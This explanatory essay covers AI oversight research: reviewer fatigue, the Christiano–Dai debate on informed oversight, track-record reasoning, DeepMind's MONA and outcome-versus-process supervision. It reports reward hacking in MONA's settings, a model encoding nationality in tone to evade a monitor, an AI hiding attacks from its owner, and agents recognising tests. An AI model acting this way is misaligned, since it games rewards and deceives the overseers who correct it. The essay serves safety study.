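Wen and colleagues' reviewers were short of time, but they did not have to stay good at judging for months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, its user gradually stops paying attention to what she approves. She also does less of the work herself and loses the skill needed to spot a mistake.

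They then argue that this can feed back into training without anyone intending it. Developers often treat approvals, completed tasks and similar behaviour as signs of success. If a tired person approves whatever sounds fluent and a developer rewards the agent for those approvals, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is worse.

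As an invented example, suppose an alert reviewer approves 90 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones. If approval is the reward, good plans have a 70-point advantage. A tired reviewer approves 97 percent of good plans and 90 percent of bad ones, which cuts the advantage to 7 points. If a short, confident summary raises her approval rate for a bad plan by 8 points, to 98 percent, that plan does better than a good plan with a full explanation, at 97 percent.

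Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. Their position paper reports no new experiments and draws on research about automation, studies of people who use AI systems, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Some of this evidence concerns other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Together, the evidence makes the first half of the argument, that overseers get worse at their job, fairly plausible. Testing the second half would require training one agent on tired people's approvals and another on alert people's, then comparing the two.

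In the experiment with planted coding defects, participants seemed to relax after the agent got a single task right. This is some evidence that an AI's work can change the person who judges it, though it comes from only a few people.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise a series of actions as it carries them out. They also argue that training on human preferences will not correct the problem, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers, and the preferences would come from the same worn-down reviewers.

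Some of their remedies don't depend on the reviewer noticing that she is tired. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's work and give a break to reviewers who miss them. It can also rotate reviewers between tasks and check whether they are spending less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the monitor.

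A developer could also reward an agent for an approval only when the reviewer has recently caught planted errors. This would keep the judgements of the most exhausted reviewers out of training. But it tests reviewers only on the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant, and training may lead the agent to make other errors that reviewers miss.

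## Must an overseer understand a strategy before approving it?

An overseer who refuses to approve anything she does not understand permanently gives up a large range of things an AI could do for her. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the vault example, made this point in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In his example, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can build the accelerator and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand the design.

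Building the particle accelerator and waiting to see how it performs is outcome-based endorsement of an open-world action. The engineers can measure the beam on the first day, but they cannot yet measure how the machine will behave after ten years, and they may not think to check whether it does anything besides accelerate particles.

How much an overseer loses by refusing to approve a strategy it doesn't understand depends partly on what other people do. Christiano said that competitive pressure was, in a sense, the only reason there was a problem. If everyone's property were secure, a cautious group could study each design before building it. But a country that is ten years ahead in technology will probably claim more of the world's unclaimed resources, so a group that stops to understand its AI falls behind one that does not. He guessed that about a third of the problem might remain without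 competition, because most people would still want nicer things next year.

### Why not approve what works?

Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, debated this in the comments on one of Christiano's essays about rewards for AI systems. Dai first asked why an overseer shouldn't give a low rating to any action whose reason it can't follow. This cautious approach would limit the agent to what its overseer can judge, but the overseer could improve too. In Christiano's own proposal, iterated amplification, a person judges the agent with help from several copies of it, so the judge gets better as the agent does.

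Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that human intelligence probably relies on many regularities that are similarly hard to explain. An overseer who rejects these actions must do without them until she and her AI assistants can explain them. By then the agent will be more capable and will know other useful actions that are even harder to explain.

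Dai then asked why seeing that such an action worked wasn't enough for the overseer to approve it. Christiano answered that if "well it worked, didn't it?" is a good enough reason, the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why the action was bad even though it looked good.

His example was an AI that defends a computer network. Its owner rewards it whenever it looks as if nobody has attacked her, so the AI searches for actions that will make her think so. It could stop the attacks, or it could disable whatever would have let her notice them. She sees a quiet network either way, but the AI may know which it has done.

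Dai objected that people run the same risk without any AI. Suppose an administrator has an unreliable attack detector and tries several ways of protecting his network. One of them happens to fool the detector, so he sees no attacks and uses that method more. Christiano had already accepted part of this point. He wrote that an overseer sometimes expects an action to go well because similar actions have gone well, and that she needs this kind of reasoning. The danger can therefore arise even if she rates every action before seeing its results.

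They agreed that people must sometimes act on what has worked. Christiano was concerned about searches much more powerful than the administrator's few attempts. Training adjusts an agent over a very large number of attempts, which teaches it a great deal about which actions lead to a high rating. He said a person who ran an equally powerful search by other means would be in the same danger.

Dai also suggested that the agent could explain its proposals. Christiano saw two difficulties. First, the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and an agent that seeks approval has no incentive to tell her. A second AI could argue against the first, but nobody had shown that such debates reliably expose bad proposals. Second, an agent can learn things from complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation would convey.

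### What the overseer would need to know

Most artifacts are easier to check than actions, but suppose someone trains an AI to paint original pictures. Examining a finished painting alone can't tell her whether it is original, because that depends on which other paintings the AI used. If the AI looks up pictures in an external store, she can check which ones it opened, but she has no such record of pictures it memorised during training.

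Christiano calls the missing ability informed oversight, which means that the overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises the problem with an agent that produces an output $y$ and receives the reward $B(y)$, the overseer's estimate of the output's true value $U(y)$. Maximising the reward amounts to maximising the true value if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict the estimate's errors. Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent can fail to produce such an estimate. For example, an AI that copied one of ten million paintings may know which one it copied, while the overseer would have to search them all.

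Ascription universality is Christiano's attempt to define an overseer without this disadvantage. *Towards formalizing universality* describes it as the property of a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. "Ascription" means working out what a computation believes by any reasonable method, including examining how it works, so an AI can't hide a belief by answering falsely. Roughly, the system is universal if we would always adopt its answer, even after learning what the simpler computation believes. A universal overseer would know that the painting was a copy if the AI knew it.

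Nobody has shown how to build such an overseer, and the definition has a gap. Suppose a deceptive AI writes a long table of answers, and a simple program looks them up. The program has no beliefs to uncover, but its answers are as deceptive as the AI's own. The overseer must therefore also have the knowledge that went into producing the program, which for a trained AI includes any knowledge that went into its training.

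### Less than full understanding

Informed oversight requires much less than a full understanding of the agent. Christiano's example is linear regression, a method that fits a weighted sum to data. A company might use it to predict a server's monthly cost from its memory, processors and hours of use. A computer finds the weights in a fraction of a second, while a person choosing them by hand would take much longer and do worse. But the fitted formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, so she can rely on it without being able to explain why each weight has the value it does.

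Christiano also allows an overseer to trust an intuition because it has worked. The overseer has an extra obligation only when the intuition reflects other facts that she can't test against the same record. He mentions the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating theorems without proving them. People could come to trust Ramanujan's intuition by proving some of the theorems, but they would need some further reason to believe any claims from the same intuition that they could not test.

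The engineers considering the accelerator could therefore approve a design without following all the physics, but they would have to find out whether the AI knows of a reason to reject it.

### What a track record can show

Suppose the AI has designed 100 components for the accelerator, engineers have tested each one, and all of them worked. Before the tests, the engineers considered three possibilities:

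- the AI is always right, with probability 0.90;
- it is right only where checked, so its designs work in the cases that the engineers can test and may fail elsewhere, with probability 0.09;
- it is right nine times in ten, whether or not anybody checks, with probability 0.01.

An AI that is right nine times in ten would pass all 100 tests with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The other two would certainly pass. Each updated probability is the starting probability multiplied by the chance of passing, rescaled so that the three add up to one.

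| Tests passed | Always right | Right only where checked | Right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.00003% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% | practically 0% |

The tests eliminate the AI that makes occasional mistakes everywhere. But they do not change the odds between an AI that is always right and one that is right only where checked, because both predict a perfect record:

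$$\frac{0.90\times 1^{100}}{0.09\times 1^{100}}=10.$$

The odds are ten to one after 100 tests and would still be ten to one after a million. The engineers' confidence that the AI is always right, rather than right only where checked, comes entirely from what they believed before testing.

Christiano accepted this kind of reasoning as a basis for trust, provided the overseer starts out thinking the AI is more likely to be right in general than to be right only where she can check. Dai thought this condition was too weak, because the probability that the AI is right only where checked might still be almost 50 percent, and a training scheme might rely on such judgements many times. Even if the odds were ten to one that each AI was right in general, a company relying on ten AIs with independent faults would have a 61 percent chance that at least one was right only where checked.

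Christiano answered that such an AI is probably not catastrophic. It becomes catastrophic if it pursues its own goals and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. Without such goals, its errors outside the tests may do only limited damage, as errors in ordinary engineering do.

Surprise tests can improve the odds. Suppose the engineers secretly test 50 designs that the AI expects nobody to test, and an AI that is right only where it expects to be checked would get one in ten of these wrong. If all 50 work, the odds rise from ten to one to about 1,900 to one. Surprise tests cannot help with designs that nobody can test, such as components that fail only after thirty years.

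For those, the engineers need evidence from inside the AI. Suppose that an inspection of its workings raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the AI is right only where checked, and 5 percent of the time if it is always right. If the inspection raises no alarm, the odds that the AI is always right rise from 10 to one to $10\times 0.95/0.20$, or about 48 to one. Informed oversight would be an inspection that almost never missed an AI that is right only where checked.

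### Training on what the overseer foresees

Nobody has such an inspection, so some researchers have turned the cautious option into a training method. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's method meant to stop agents from learning long plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. This is the method with two rewards per step that David Lindner, a member of the team, described on AXRP.

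Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to raise the rewards for that step and every later one. If step $i$ earns $r_i$ and the task ends at step $T$, training aims for a high value of

$$r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T,$$

sometimes with less weight on later rewards. MONA replaces this with

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that seem sensible to the overseer. She doesn't have to recognise a harmful plan, because an agent trained like this gains nothing now from rewards that the plan would bring later.

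MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step.

In the first setting, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, such as "no", so a program that always gave that answer would pass. The model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both models started with instructions to program badly, which left room for improvement but makes the setting less realistic.

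In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow matched that decision only 70 percent of the time.

After ordinary training, the model made better decisions than the rewritten facts should have allowed, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's income and expenses as showing "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an otherwise identical English teacher it emphasized how little money she had left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The performance of the model trained with MONA hardly changed, and was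 about as good as it could be without using nationality.

The model appears to have learned to hide from the monitor, though a mistake in one run makes this less certain. The researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to state nationality openly before training.

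The third setting was a grid with two boxes and a hole, based on an example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent earned one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. An agent trained over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earned nothing by itself, so MONA gave the agent no incentive to do it.

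### When the overseer looks at the result

MONA depends on keeping later results out of the approval. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each loan summary on how well a fixed copy of the model made decisions using it. The summaries began to encode nationality again, and the fixed copy detected the hints.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, improved their shopping chatbots by showing the judge a simulated outcome. Hindsight helped because a wrong recommendation was a fault in a single piece of advice, which the simulation exposed. In the loan case, the result showed only that the decision was correct, so an overseer who relied on it would have approved the summary that used nationality. Farquhar and colleagues recommend judging by foresight and using other methods to address faults in a single step.

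An overseer who relies on other people's predictions can run into the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that she asks a prediction market how good a decision the agent will make from each loan summary. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would predict a good score without mentioning why. She would approve the summary, and training would reinforce the trick.

MONA also leaves several dangers. The agent can still gain from a single step that misleads the overseer, such as writing a program that looks for the expected test cases and prints the stored answers. It may also do harm for reasons that training did not create. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but they acknowledge uncertainty about how small the steps would have to be for an AI far more capable than people.

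### The price of foresight

The well-known example of what MONA would give up is Move 37, which the AI system AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder but recognised it as brilliant after the game. An overseer who judged moves by her own foresight would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained on her ratings would have struggled to learn it. Giving up such moves would have brought no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning completely. The same is true of AlphaDev's sorting routines.

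Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA when nobody can trust the evaluation of outcomes. In January 2025 they advised against using it on then-current systems because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it became catastrophic. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence about that judgement, because OpenAI estimates that monitors would have caught it early, but those monitors were not running.

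Steven Byrnes expects this drawback to be much greater for more advanced AI. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, he discusses an earlier version of the idea. He imagines someone writing an email who believes that the world will end just before it is sent, and that their boss will then judge how sensible it looks. The writer cares about the recipient's reaction only because the boss may have anticipated it. After sending the email, the writer is surprised that the world still exists, and writes the next one with the same belief.

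An agent like this would avoid steps that make sense only to someone who knows the whole project. Suppose an engineer chooses an odd spacing for the accelerator's magnets because of three experiments that failed last month. An overseer who saw only this step would probably reject it. To judge it properly, she would have to learn most of what the engineer learned, and that could take almost as much work as repeating the project.

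Byrnes accepts that the method avoids rewarding an AI for seizing money or influence in the real world, but he is less confident that the AI would have no long-term aims. To predict its overseer's opinions well, an AI must form expectations about the future, and training may also give it preferences about the future. The overseer's approval strengthens these preferences as long as they help the AI propose steps she likes. If they later conflict with what she wants, the AI might do something irreversible before she can correct it. Byrnes also expects training to make the AI's explanations gradually more manipulative wherever she can't check them.

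A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), shows that a perfect overseer may be hard to replace. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the DeepMind team had released. In the box game, the agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7 percent. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

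Heath then trained a program to predict whether each move would lead to intended or cheating behaviour, and used its predictions as the approval. In his best run the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe.

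### Does training on outcomes cost more?

An overseer who marks every step gives an agent more information per attempt than one who marks only the result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, learning from results alone is harder by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, although many researchers had assumed the difference was much larger.

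They consider an agent that learns from recorded attempts of $H$ steps each. With process supervision, the record contains the true reward for every step. With outcome supervision, it contains only their sum,

$$R=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^{*}(s_h,a_h),$$

where $r^{*}(s_h,a_h)$ is the true reward for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$. Totals can reveal the value of single steps if the steps occur in enough combinations. If steps A and B together earn 5, A and C earn 3, and B and C earn 4, then A must be worth 2, B 3 and C 1. Jia and colleagues fit a reward for each step in a similar way, choosing the rewards that best match the recorded totals.

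Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total of an agent $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted rewards predict. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the difference is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which the agent takes any action in any state more often than the recorded attempts did.

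Surprisingly, $C$ refers to single steps. Suppose each attempt has 20 independent choices between two options. The recorded choices were random, and the new agent makes the same 20 choices every time. Each of its choices is twice as common as in the record, so $C$ is 2. Its whole sequence is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as common. If the bound had depended on whole sequences, learning from totals might have needed far more data.

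However, this advantage can disappear for language models. When discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues note that a model's state usually contains all the text so far. Two different beginnings then lead to different states, so coverage of the last step is essentially coverage of the whole sequence.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that process supervision needs fewer examples by a factor that grows like $n/\log n$ for a chain of $n$ steps, because an agent that sees only a wrong final answer must search for the step that caused it. The factor is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The theorem of Jia and colleagues allows a difference of this size, since $n/\log n$ grows more slowly than $n$.

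If the total reward includes everything that matters, the theorem supports outcome-based endorsement in training, and a developer with good coverage may have no fundamental need to pay people to mark steps. Jia and colleagues suggest that observed advantages of marking steps probably come from weaknesses in current algorithms. Such weaknesses may partly explain the advantage that *Let's Verify Step by Step* measured, but that advantage could also reflect the wrong reasoning that final-answer checks accepted. This would violate the theorem's assumption that the recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards.

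This assumption is why the theorem does not help the head of infrastructure. In the earlier example, resizing servers was worth 21 to the company and deleting the backups was worth −79. The theorem applies if the recorded totals contain these values. If they come from the bill, both actions are recorded as 21, and deletion will look as good as resizing in the fitted rewards. More data only makes the estimate of the wrong value more precise. Marking the steps by how much each lowers the bill would have the same result. An overseer who read the step "delete the backups" before marking it might object, but the theorem's comparison leaves out that benefit because it assumes correct rewards in both cases.

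### When an explanation is wrong

The heart-drug trial supports approving a strategy based on its results. Doctors had a plausible explanation of why the drugs should save lives, so the drugs would have been approved under a rule that required only an explanation. Researchers stopped the drugs by counting deaths, and they didn't need to understand how the drugs worked to do that.

The case for understanding a strategy before approving it rests on a difference between a drug and a trained agent. Developers chose the heart drugs for their effect on extra beats, and nothing selected them for keeping patients alive during a trial and killing them afterwards. A drug also can't tell whether its patient is in a trial. The engineers could therefore assign a very low starting probability to a drug being "right only where checked", and a long record of good results would then justify a lot of trust.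 Training selects an agent by its scores, and a capable agent may recognise a test, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. For such an agent, the starting probability should be higher, and no number of passed tests will lower it.

Developers already use a partial form of informed oversight when they read an agent's written reasoning. The reasoning can show that the agent knows its result is a cheat, even if the overseer could not have discovered this herself. But an agent may know things it does not write down, especially if developers have trained on its reasoning.
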